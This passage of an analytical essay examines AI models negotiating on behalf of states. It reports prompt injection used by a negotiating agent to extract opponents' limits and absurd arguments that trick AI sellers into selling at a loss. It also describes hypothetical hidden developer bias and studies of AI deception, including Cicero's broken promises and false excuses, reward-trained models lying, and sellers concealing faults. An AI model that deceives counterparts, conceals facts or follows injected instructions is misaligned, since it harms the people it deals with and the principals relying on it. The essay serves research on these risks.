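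This generosity hardly affects the group's total, because what one player gives away, another keeps. In the territorial dispute, a 45–55 split and a 60–40 split likewise both add up to 100. Qian and colleagues suspect that a tougher opponent could exploit such a delegate, but they never mixed people, language models and Bayesian agents in one game. Their language models date from 2024, and newer ones may concede less.

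Weak bargaining would look to A's government like a series of small concessions, each with a plausible reason. The best test would be to give a stronger model the same mandate and rerun the talks against the same opponent. That is easy in an experiment, but after real talks A would have to use a simulated B, which might behave quite differently from the real one.

### Manipulation by the other side

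In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, one of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means sending a model text that it treats as an instruction instead of as its opponent's words. The agent got its counterparts to reveal what they would accept, then pressed them whenever they offered less.

Suppose B's delegate learns in this way that A would accept anything above 40. It can offer 41 and refuse to go higher, which leaves A with 19 less than the 60–40 split would. A's government might notice a strange message in the transcript, or that the opponent's offers are repeatedly just above A's secret minimum. If it looked only at the final terms, it would see a hard-won deal that was slightly better than war.

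In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, sellers sometimes used no trick and simply asked buyers for their budgets. The buyers had instructions to keep their budgets secret unless they had to reveal them, but many answered, and some with large budgets then paid more than the retail price. The two DeepSeek models and three of OpenAI's newer models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) never overpaid in this way.

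Stronger models can still fall for arguments that would not fool a person. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft study by Huang, Payne and colleagues, used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 odd negotiating strategies, many based on absurd claims that a human seller would dismiss. A GPT-5 buyer tried them on sellers of coffee beans over five turns. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so the seller lost money at any price below $4.

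Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. When GPT-5 played both sides without the strategies, it made no losses in 1,000 negotiations. Huang and colleagues report no such baseline for Qwen3-4B, so some of its losses may have been ordinary mistakes.

The same models resisted familiar tactics such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train and test models against manipulation that works on people. If so, a government official who reads the transcripts for signs of pressure may miss the harmful messages because they look like nonsense.

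### What hostile states could do with these weaknesses

In most of these experiments, the counterpart was a model following ordinary instructions. A hostile state would put money and people into beating one particular delegate. If A's delegate runs on a commercial model, B can probably get access to the same model and practise against it in private.

The 0.5% loss rate for GPT-5 then becomes less reassuring, because it is an average over untested arguments and an opponent could choose the best of them. If B tested 10,000 strange arguments on a copy of A's delegate and the same rate applied, about 50 would work. B could retest those 50 and save the most reliable one for the real talks. A's instructions and latest defences might still be secret, so an argument that worked in rehearsal could still fail in the real talks.

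Hostile states also have less reason to avoid tactics such as prompt injection. The agent that used prompt injection ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking because the competition also scored satisfaction. A supplier that wants repeat business faces a similar penalty, but B may not care whether A's delegate was satisfied with the talks. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations, so their results can't show how far a damaged reputation would restrain a state that has to deal with the same rival for decades.

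Tricking a delegate may be less useful when no court can enforce the resulting deal. If B's delegate talks A's into accepting 41, A's government can refuse to sign, or sign and later break the agreement. But it can't make B forget that A would settle for 41. A delegate may therefore harm its state more by giving away information than by accepting a bad offer, and checking the final terms comes too late to prevent the leak. A could keep its true minimum out of the delegate's instructions and have the delegate refer offers back, but the delegate might then turn down a deal that A would have wanted.

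Another defence is to limit what the other side can say. Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment with models that could exchange only numerical offers, acceptances and refusals. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of possible gains captured fell from 95% to 93%. These losses are small, given that the restriction removes most of the opportunity for persuasion. It would suit a dispute over a sum of money better than a peace treaty, whose terms have to be written in words.

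Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a looser restriction, a program that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before the other side receives it. This made results more consistent for both models they tested, in 30 trials per condition. But a message can follow every rule and still be manipulative. Even a procedure that rewards honesty may not produce it. In a separate experiment, they ran an auction in which a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to it. One model did so every time and the other in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were close to that value.

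The strongest counterevidence is that crude mistakes disappear quickly as models improve. The best models that Liang and Xu tested never agreed to a loss when they bargained against copies of themselves, and today's models are more capable. Arithmetic errors may soon matter very little between major powers. Manipulation is different because B gets better at finding new arguments as A gets better at resisting them. Huang and colleagues recommend using the same kind of automated search to find weaknesses before an attacker does, but A would have to fix every weakness that matters, since B needs only one to succeed.

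### Influence by the developer

A model's bargaining habits come partly from the company that trained it. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model bargain with each other, buyers received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the companies' strongest models faced one another, Google's Gemini-3-Pro received 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max received only 27% as a seller. Liang and Xu could not identify which part of the training caused these differences, and nothing in the study suggests that they were deliberate. A government that chose Qwen3-Max for its high general ability could still get a poor seller.

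A developer can also influence a delegate on purpose. It may do so openly, through contract terms or by training the model to refuse certain tasks. Suppose A has the weapon that would move the Nash solution from 60–40 to 70–30, and B will hear about it only if A's delegate mentions it. If the developer's rules forbid threats, A gets 60 instead of 70. But A knows about the rule and can send a human diplomat to make the threat.

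Hidden influence would be harder to deal with. A developer with business interests in B might train its model to settle a little early, so that A gets 57 instead of 60. No single negotiation would reveal this. A could compare the model's results with those of other companies' models over many talks, but a clean record would prove little, because the developer might be waiting for one important crisis.

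The American dispute over Anthropic concerns how far a government may act on such fears, though it is about military use in general rather than negotiation. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling, describes how the conflict developed. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in his department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

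According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic said that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance. The department said that it, not a private company, had to decide which functions its AI tools could safely perform. If Anthropic was right about Claude, its limits on Claude's use would protect the government from an unreliable tool. But the department's objection would still hold, because a principal that can't overrule its supplier doesn't fully control its delegate.

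Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the government had issued two designations under different laws, so two courts considered them. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reports that the company won in California, where Judge Rita Lin found on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for refusing the two uses. The Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin found this inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company was "a saboteur who would poison its software".

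The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk covered by the law. The court had refused to pause the designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against judges managing how the department obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

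On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

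A state choosing a delegate can reasonably worry about the developer's influence, even if the American government's treatment of Anthropic was unlawful. A developer that can change a model can change how it bargains, and the state may be unable to tell. But excluding one developer helps only if the replacement's developer is easier to trust. A state could build its own model, but it might negotiate less well. Suppose the state's own model would lose 8 points through poor bargaining, while a foreign one would lose 3 through hidden bias. The foreign model is the better choice in an ordinary negotiation, but it could be disastrous if its developer would side with the enemy in a war.

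## Choosing a delegate tougher than oneself

A principal can also gain from a delegate whose aims differ from its own. Suppose A would settle for 60 but appoints a delegate that will go to war rather than accept less than 75. If B knows this and can't change it, B yields, as in the game of Chicken, and A gets 15 more than the least it would have accepted.

Strategic delegation means giving a delegate aims that differ from one's own, to change how the opponent behaves. A chose the delegate in this example because it would fight where A would rather accept 60, which means it is not a faithful delegate.

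### Toughness by mistake

Many delegates are tough by accident. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) scored how rigidly people and language models held their positions when bargaining over a price. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72, a seller running on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74, and a buyer running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008. Training can also make an agent overconfident. Hammond and colleagues warn that this could be catastrophic in high-stakes talks if the agent has practised only against opponents with similar tactics. An opponent that doesn't know about a delegate's accidental stubbornness has no reason to yield to it, so a stalemate is likely.

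A principal may also misinform its delegate to compensate for a flaw in the delegate. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) describes a bidding agent that never bids more than 40% of the value its principal reports, although the best bid is half the true value. A principal who values the object at 100 should therefore report 125, so that the agent bids 50. Dube proved that misreporting benefits the principal exactly when some other report would lead the delegate to a better action than an honest report would. When Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, honest reporting earned the principal less than it could have with every model.

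The false report in Dube's example would be worth making even if the other bidders never reacted to it, but strategic delegation works only if the opponent reacts. If B ignored the toughness of A's delegate and offered 60 anyway, A would end up in a war it didn't want.

### Schelling's bargaining agent

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), illustrates the tactic with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller knows this, so has little reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will go no higher than $16,000. If the buyer is instead an agent whose board has authorised only $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, a seller who knows this must take $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller has already made an equally firm commitment to $19,000, there is no sale, which gives both sides a reason to commit first.

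The board's agent is tough because of its instructions, but an agent can also be tough because its interests differ from those of the party it represents. An insurance company can threaten to sue more credibly than a driver can, since it needs a reputation for carrying out such threats. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling added examples from war, such as giving South Korean troops access to prisoner-of-war camps so that they could release prisoners on their own. He also described a small game in which a player gets 1 if he keeps the final decision and 3 if he irrevocably hands it to a third party with different payoffs, even after paying the third party from his winnings. Schelling concluded that it can be rational to choose an irrational agent.

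### Two firms and their managers

Economists later applied the idea to companies, whose owners usually leave decisions to managers. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) considers a monopolist facing a possible newcomer. The newcomer profits only if the monopolist doesn't fight, and once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist earns more by tolerating it than by fighting. The newcomer will therefore enter if the monopolist's manager maximises profit. If the manager were known to care more about beating rivals than about profit, the newcomer would stay out, expecting a fight, and the monopolist would earn more.

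In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), the owners of competing firms choose their managers' pay before the managers choose how much to produce. For example, two firms might sell the same product at a price of 15 minus their total output, with each unit costing 3 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units. The price is 7, and each firm earns 4 × (7 − 3) = 16.

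Now suppose one owner bases the manager's pay 20% on profit and 80% on sales revenue. The manager counts all the revenue but only a fifth of the cost, and so acts as if a unit cost 0.6. If *m* is the unit cost a manager acts on, that manager's best output is

(15 − *m* − the rival's output)/2.

Solving this for both firms gives 5.6 units for the aggressive manager and 3.2 for the normal one. The price falls to 6.2. The aggressive manager's firm earns 5.6 × 3.2 = 17.92 and the other earns 3.2 × 3.2 = 10.24. Overproducing is wasteful on its own, but here it raises the firm's profit because the rival cuts output. If both managers are aggressive, each produces 4.8 units, the price drops to 5.4, and each firm earns 11.52.

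| | Firm 2: normal manager | Firm 2: aggressive manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: normal manager** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Firm 1: aggressive manager** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The choice of manager is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each owner earns more with an aggressive manager, whether the rival's manager is normal (17.92 against 16) or aggressive (11.52 against 10.24), yet both owners would earn more if both chose normal managers than if both chose aggressive ones. Against a normal manager, an owner would earn slightly more still, 18, with a manager who ignored costs completely. But if the rival's manager acts on a cost of 0.6, the best reply is a manager who does the same, so when both managers act on that cost, neither owner has a reason to change.

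Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort their managers' aims less when they are unsure what costs will be. A tough delegate can cancel an opponent's advantage in moving first. According to *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011), firms do better the later their managers commit to an output. In one example without delegation, the firm that commits first earns 18 and its rival earns 9. With delegation, the second firm's owner appoints a manager who will produce heavily in any case, so the first firm has to produce less. It then earns 8 and its rival earns 12.

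Evidence that real owners behave this way is mixed at best. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested such a model against data on managers' pay and did not confirm its predictions. The effects of profits and sales on pay varied widely between firms and industries.

### Secret instructions

The calculation assumes that each manager knows how the other is paid. Suppose firm 1 appoints an aggressive manager in secret. Firm 2 expects a normal one and produces 4 units. Firm 1's manager produces 5.2, the price falls to 5.8, and firm 1 earns 14.56, less than the 16 it would have earned with a normal manager.

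An announcement doesn't solve the problem if the owner can secretly go back on it. Suppose firm 2 believes that firm 1's manager is aggressive and cuts its output to 3.2 units. Firm 1 can now quietly tell its manager to maximise profit. The manager produces 4.4 units and the firm earns 19.36, more than the 17.92 it would earn by keeping its word. Firm 2 can work this out in advance, so it ignores the announcement and produces 4 units. Both firms then earn 16. They avoid the Prisoner's Dilemma because neither can gain from a tough manager that its rival can't observe.

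Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked when a contract can work as a commitment even though outsiders can't see it. He found that it can't if everyone knows both that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. These conditions seldom hold for people. For example, a company may pay its sales staff commission to make them work hard. Rivals who know this don't need to see a contract to expect the staff to push for volume. Katz showed that terms written only to motivate an agent or share risk can also work as a commitment.

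An AI delegate doesn't need a commission to make an effort, so this kind of accidental commitment may be weaker. Training could provide a substitute. If everyone knew that a particular model held out for high prices when selling, and that its users couldn't easily change this, choosing that model would itself be a commitment.

Repeated play can also reveal what a principal has hidden. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied people who use learning programs to play the same game many times. The programs never see each other's instructions. Each adjusts to what the others have done, to get results about as good as any single fixed action would have given. If a firm understates its costs to its own program, the program overproduces, and the rival's program learns to produce less.

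The paper's main example is the same duopoly measured in smaller units. When both firms understate their costs, each firm's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/50, the same proportional drop as from 16 to 11.52. AI delegates that trade every day could therefore reproduce the Prisoner's Dilemma without disclosure, by learning from their record of past trades. Two states in their first serious crisis have no such record.

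### Prompts, fine-tuned models and published mandates

A prompt, the written instructions a model receives, is a poor commitment because the opponent normally can't see it and the principal can rewrite it in seconds. However, in *LLM Rationalis?*, sellers running on three of OpenAI's smaller models often disclosed their lowest price early, although their instructions forbade it. Such a leak could even help A if its delegate really would refuse anything below 75, but B would have to believe that the leaked text was genuine, when A could easily have planted it, and that A wouldn't change it.

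Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself through further training, is harder to reverse during talks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) fine-tuned a small model to represent its principal better, which includes refusing or prolonging talks when a deal would sacrifice the principal's interests. The aim was to make the delegate faithful, but similar training could make one more stubborn than its principal. Even then, A could keep the original model and switch to it without B noticing, so B would need a way to verify which model was running.

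The other side can see a published mandate, and its strength depends on how hard it is to change. Schelling's example is a law that limits what American negotiators may accept and that Congress clearly won't meet in time to amend. A could pass such a law for its AI delegate, but the commitment would come from the legislature and would work equally well for a human diplomat. A's government could still undo the commitment by secretly instructing the delegate to ignore the mandate, if it were willing to break its own law.

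Features that make a delegate safer for its principal can make it less useful as a commitment. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individual users, the principal tightens the mandate partway through in 30% of situations. The agent must also ask before accepting some deals. These protections are sensible, but a principal who can give a delegate new orders can also order it to give in. If B knows that A can lower the minimum from 75 to 60 with one message, B can refuse 75 and wait.

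People may be reluctant to give up control to a delegate. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) predicted that participants in a pricing experiment would delegate more readily if they could override the algorithm, because earlier experiments had found that some control over the final decision increases trust.

Schelling suggested that a third party might hold a commitment if its business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating. An AI company could offer this service by refusing to alter a delegate during talks. The commitment would be more convincing if the client were a private firm than if it were a state that can order the company to alter the delegate.

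### When a softer delegate wins

Toughness raises a firm's profit in the duopoly because the rival responds to higher output by producing less. When firms compete on price, the rival can instead respond to a lower price by cutting its own. Suppose each firm sells 4 units when their prices are equal, and loses one unit to its rival for every 1 by which its price is higher. Each unit still costs 3. If both managers maximise profit, each firm again charges 7 and earns 16.

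This time, one owner appoints a soft manager who acts as if each unit costs 4.5. The manager charges 8, and with less pressure on its price, the rival raises it to 7.5. The soft manager's firm earns 17.5 and the rival earns 20.25. If both managers are soft, each firm charges 8.5 and earns 22.

| | Firm 2: normal manager | Firm 2: soft manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: normal manager** | 16, 16 | 20.25, 17.5 |
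| **Firm 1: soft manager** | 17.5, 20.25 | 22, 22 |

When firms compete on price, each owner does better with a soft manager, whichever manager the rival has, and both firms gain at their customers' expense. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes competition over quantities fiercer and competition over prices look more like collusion. Softness must be visible too, because the rival raises its price only if it expects the other manager to charge more.

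Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, showed that firms face a similar choice when they decide how fast their pricing algorithms should learn. In their example, two firms each earn 8 if both charge a high price and each lose 1 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and its rival loses 3. Each firm does better with the low price whatever its rival charges, so both algorithms eventually learn to charge it. But cutting its price gains a firm only 1 when its rival's price is high and 2 when the rival has already cut, so an algorithm that cuts quickly makes its rival follow sooner. If the rival's learning speed is 1 and both algorithms start with a 90% chance of charging the high price, a firm does best with a speed of about 0.91. In markets where a firm gains more by cutting before its rival does than after, each firm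 always benefits from learning faster.

### Which kind of contest a crisis resembles

A crisis like the game of Chicken resembles competition over quantities, because visible firmness on one side makes the other yield, so each state has a reason to appoint a tough delegate. A trade dispute in which each tariff provokes another is closer to competition over prices. A delegate known to be slow to retaliate could leave both sides better off, provided the other side responds with restraint. Such a delegate would do badly in the rearming game between A and B, because each state gains by rearming whatever the other does.

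A government may not know whether a show of force will make its rival back down or mobilise, and a rival that would have backed down early in a dispute may mobilise later as public anger grows. I expect that sending a tough delegate into a spiral of retaliation is a more dangerous error than being too soft, because a government can usually harden its position later but can't undo a war.

When both sides choose tough delegates, a smaller disagreement about who would win can also lead to war. Suppose A tells its delegate to treat war as costing A nothing. The delegate then values war at 60 instead of 40, and the Nash solution moves from 60–40 to 70–30. If B does the same, its delegate values war at 40 instead of 20, and the solution moves back to 60–40. Neither state has gained anything, but the bargaining range has shrunk from 40 points to a single division. With faithful delegates, the two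 sides' estimates of A's chance of winning could differ by up to 40 percentage points before a deal became impossible. With these tougher delegates, the states go to war if A's delegate puts that chance even one point higher than B's does.

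## Deception between delegates

A tough delegate gets a better deal only if the other side believes it is tough, and pretending to be tough is less risky than being tough. If A believes that B will go to war rather than accept less than 40, B can get 40 even if it would have taken 25. If A calls the bluff, B can still back down instead of going to war.

### Lies, bluffs, broken promises, silence and changes of plan

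*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. The Center for AI Safety notes in its newsletter that an AI system can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions, as long as its behaviour regularly misleads others and would count as deceptive in a person. One practical test for a delegate is whether it would have said the same thing if misleading the other side brought no advantage.

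| | What B's delegate does | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|
| **False statement** | It says B has 200 missiles, knowing that B has 50. | Yes. |
| **Bluff** | It says B will refuse any share below 40, though B would take 25. | Yes, if A might believe it. |
| **Broken promise** | It promises to keep troops out of the border region, and B sends them in. | Only if B or its delegate never meant to keep the promise. |
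| **Selective silence** | It doesn't mention that a reservoir in the land B is giving up is poisoned. | Yes, if it is relying on A's belief that the water is safe. |
| **Honest change of plan** | It announces a withdrawal, which B cancels when A's army advances. | No, unless it lets A go on relying on the old plan. |

If B's delegate promises not to invade and B's troops then cross the border, A knows only that B broke the promise. B may have lied or changed its mind, or an order may not have reached the troops. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) counts a change of plan as deception if the speaker doesn't announce it, because the listener goes on acting on the old promise. That seems right if the speaker had time to send a warning, but too strict if not.

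A delegate can also pass on a lie that it believes. Suppose B's government falsely tells its delegate that B has 200 missiles, so that the delegate will sound sincere when it repeats the figure to A. B has then deceived A, but the delegate hasn't lied. This happens to human diplomats too. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the UN a photograph of a bomber that he said a Cuban defector had flown. Stevenson didn't know that the CIA had painted the plane to look Cuban. A could test B's delegate for honesty and find nothing wrong, so A also needs to ask how the delegate knows what it claims.

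### Cheap talk

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes cheap talk as communication that is relevant to the payoffs but is free to send and can't be directly verified. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk conveys less information as the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose A has agreed to pay for rebuilding villages that its army damaged. The damage is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and only B's delegate knows the amount. A wants to pay exactly that amount. B wants 10 more, but no more than that, because larger sums would bring in A's inspectors. Each side is worse off the further the payment is from what it wants.

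If A believed every figure, B's delegate would add 10. A would expect this and subtract 10, so the delegate would add 20, and so on. But A can believe a vaguer report. If B's delegate says only whether the damage is below or above 30, A pays the average for that range, which is 15 for below and 65 for above. When the damage is exactly 30, B wants 40, which is equally far from both payments. When the damage is lower, B prefers 15, and when it is higher, B prefers 65, so the delegate has no reason to lie.

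If B wanted only 2 more than the damage, its delegate could credibly distinguish up to five ranges of damage. If B wanted 25 more, its delegate would always report heavy damage, and A would ignore the report and pay 50. Game theorists call this "babbling". In laboratory tests, people also convey less as their interests diverge, though they tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes how listeners, in turn, may trust a message too much even when they know the sender's incentives.

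A delegate's claims about the lowest offer it would accept carry almost no information, like B's earlier claims about how much it would lose in a war. Enemies can still communicate usefully about things they both want the truth known about, such as the route of an ambulance convoy.

### Signals that cost a liar more

An action can be more convincing than a statement if a liar would lose more by taking it than an honest party would. Suppose A and B could go to war over a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning and would suffer losses of 10 in the fighting, and the delegates split the gains from peace equally. B gets 40 if A thinks B's losses in a war would be 10, but only 30 if A thinks they would be 30. B therefore gains 10 by convincing A of the lower figure.

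Now suppose B can call up its reserves, which costs 5 if B is well prepared for war and 15 if it isn't. B would gain 5 from the call-up if it were prepared and lose 5 if it weren't, so A can treat the call-up as proof that B is prepared. If the call-up cost 5 in either case, B would do it whether or not it was prepared, and A would learn nothing.

In the board game Diplomacy, a player's moves can be misleading signals. Seven players control European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing binds them to what they said. Meta's AI Diplodocus played a version without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, on a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. After an early incursion, Diplodocus repeatedly supported his units in ways that served no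 tactical purpose. He took this as an offer of alliance and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. The friendly moves required no less sacrifice from a real ally than from a deceiver, so they were weak evidence of friendship.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Meta's Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by exchanging messages. In 2022 it played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people and averaged a score of 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, the designers wanted an honest agent because strong players depend on alliances and find honesty more useful than beginners do.

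*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of Cicero. A planning module chose Cicero's moves for the current turn, and a language model wrote messages to match them. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, then played the latest version at the end of the turn. Filters rejected messages that contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position. The researchers called Cicero "largely honest and helpful".

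A member of Meta's team said that Cicero never backstabs intentionally but sometimes changes its mind. Park and colleagues disagreed after reading the transcripts. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argued that a change of mind couldn't explain a promise made after Cicero had planned the betrayal. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Cicero could technically have changed its plan between every pair of messages, but calls that an absurd way to think about deception.

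Cicero's plans at the time of each message could show which account is right, but the transcript alone can't. Either way, the honesty rule had several gaps. It tied messages only to the moves Cicero planned for the current turn. For later turns, Cicero used a model that imitated human players, so its long-term promises had no real plan behind them. In a small test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught 65% of them. Cicero also didn't have to tell an ally when its plan changed.

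According to Zijlstra, the filters also silenced Cicero when it had decided to betray someone. It generated honest messages about its intentions, rejected them all as strategically harmful, and sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. This excuse was false, but the rule covered only planned moves, not past events. Players often accepted the excuse the first time.

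Wongkamjan and colleagues give reason to doubt Park's claim, made to Courthouse News, that Cicero had become "a master of deception". They ran 24 games between people and Cicero, and detected broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero. Only about half of the cases their software flagged were real, and it missed vague promises such as an offer of alliance. Still, the results don't suggest that Cicero broke its word more often than people did, and their other experiments suggest that it won mainly through better tactics.

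### Instructed, rewarded and unprompted deception

More recent experiments use general-purpose language models. Their deception rates are hard to compare, partly because researchers prompted the models differently and counted different things as lies.

Some researchers tell a model to deceive, which tests how well it can deceive but not how readily it would do so on its own. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, instructed one of six negotiators to sabotage a deal by isolating another party. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had models play Turkey, surrounded by enemies, in the board game Diplomacy and told them which method of persuasion to use. Lies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but so did sincere apologies. A small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other powers, so stronger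 models might have been harder to fool.

Training can reward deception without anyone asking for it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible when buying or selling groceries, with a reward that made no reference to honesty or lying. GPT-5.2 rated the model's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying. Training lowered the score by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. One trained seller got prices so high that the untrained buyer lost money on average.

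Models also deceive without being instructed or specially trained to. In the same study, five off-the-shelf models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty when they knew both sides' limits and the other side didn't. In one negotiation, a Claude seller that could accept $1.29 for a bag of rice asked for $1.95, about 51% more, and called it a fair price.

This dishonesty earned them little. The side that didn't know the other's limit got 58% to 70% of the gains, the opposite of what theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side's claims weren't convincing enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's ambitious opening offers were not scrutinized.

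Hiding a fault appears to pay better than misstating the lowest acceptable price, probably because buyers expect sellers to misstate that price but may not think to ask about a fault. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), sellers knew about a transmission fault that would lower the price. Every model tested withheld this information when the fault threatened the sale, and a monitor flagged between 83 and 179 deceptive acts per 100 negotiations. Sellers got higher prices when they weren't monitored. If buyers' expectations do explain the difference, a hostile state would gain more by hiding a fact that its rival doesn't know to ask about than by exaggerating its resolve.

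Broken promises are common, but many may not be deceptive. Duffy and colleagues tracked four models, each playing France in eight games. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. The models broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. Some of the broken support promises were probably mistakes, because the models found support orders especially difficult and often issued invalid ones. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises.

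In Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, nine models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases across six simple games. However, the researchers had written the announcements, and each model saw the others' announcements before acting, so a model that changed course might have been responding sensibly to this information. For example, in a game about a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half the players go, a player who announces a visit and then stays away may help the others. Most of the models' reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

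*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' declared intentions with their next moves in a sustainability game. The two differed 44% of the time when the agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they did, but outright backstabbing never exceeded about 2% of declarations. Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises showed similar gaps between signals and actions. The 44% rate suggests that a government choosing a delegate may get one whose stated plans are unreliable, even if it never asks the agent to deceive anyone.

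### The honest delegate's dilemma

Suppose B's delegate never lies and always answers questions, and A knows this. Whether B benefits depends on what A would have done without the information.

In the earlier case, A can make one final demand and thinks war would cost B 30 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Without reliable information, A demands 90 and accepts a 40% risk of war. With an honest answer, A demands 90 if the cost is 30 and 70 if it is 10, and there is no war. A's average payoff rises from 74 to 82. B's stays at 18, because A's demand leaves B with exactly what it could expect from war. B needs some bargaining power to get a share of the benefit from honesty.

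Now suppose the probability that war would cost B 30 is only 0.3. Without reliable information, A makes the safe demand of 70, and B gets 30. If B's delegate admits that war would cost 30, A demands 90 and B gets 10. War was unlikely either way, so the admission only reduces B's share by 20.

Refusing to answer would protect B only if the delegate also refuses when the truth would help. If it says "10" when the cost is 10 and stays silent when the cost is 30, A will know that silence means 30. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued similarly in 1981 that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods, buyers assume the worst of those who don't.

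Honesty has a further advantage when the parties negotiate repeatedly. Suppose a lie would gain B 20 today, while being trusted is worth 5 to it in every later negotiation. If A is sure to discover the lie, B does better by being honest when the chance of another negotiation after each one is above 80%. If A would discover only half of such lies, that chance has to be above about 89%. Zijlstra makes the same point about Diplomacy, where players must lie sparingly because every lie makes the next one less believable. Marketplace operators can also punish lying, for example with the reputation penalties designed for trading agents in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), but hostile states have no such operator to impose penalties.

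An honest delegate whose honesty goes unrecognised is in the worst position, because opponents believe its admissions but not its claims of strength. Cicero had this problem. Its human opponents suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of one another's, although it broke fewer commitments than they did. By their own account, they also lied to it more, in about 5% of their messages compared with about 2% of those to other people.

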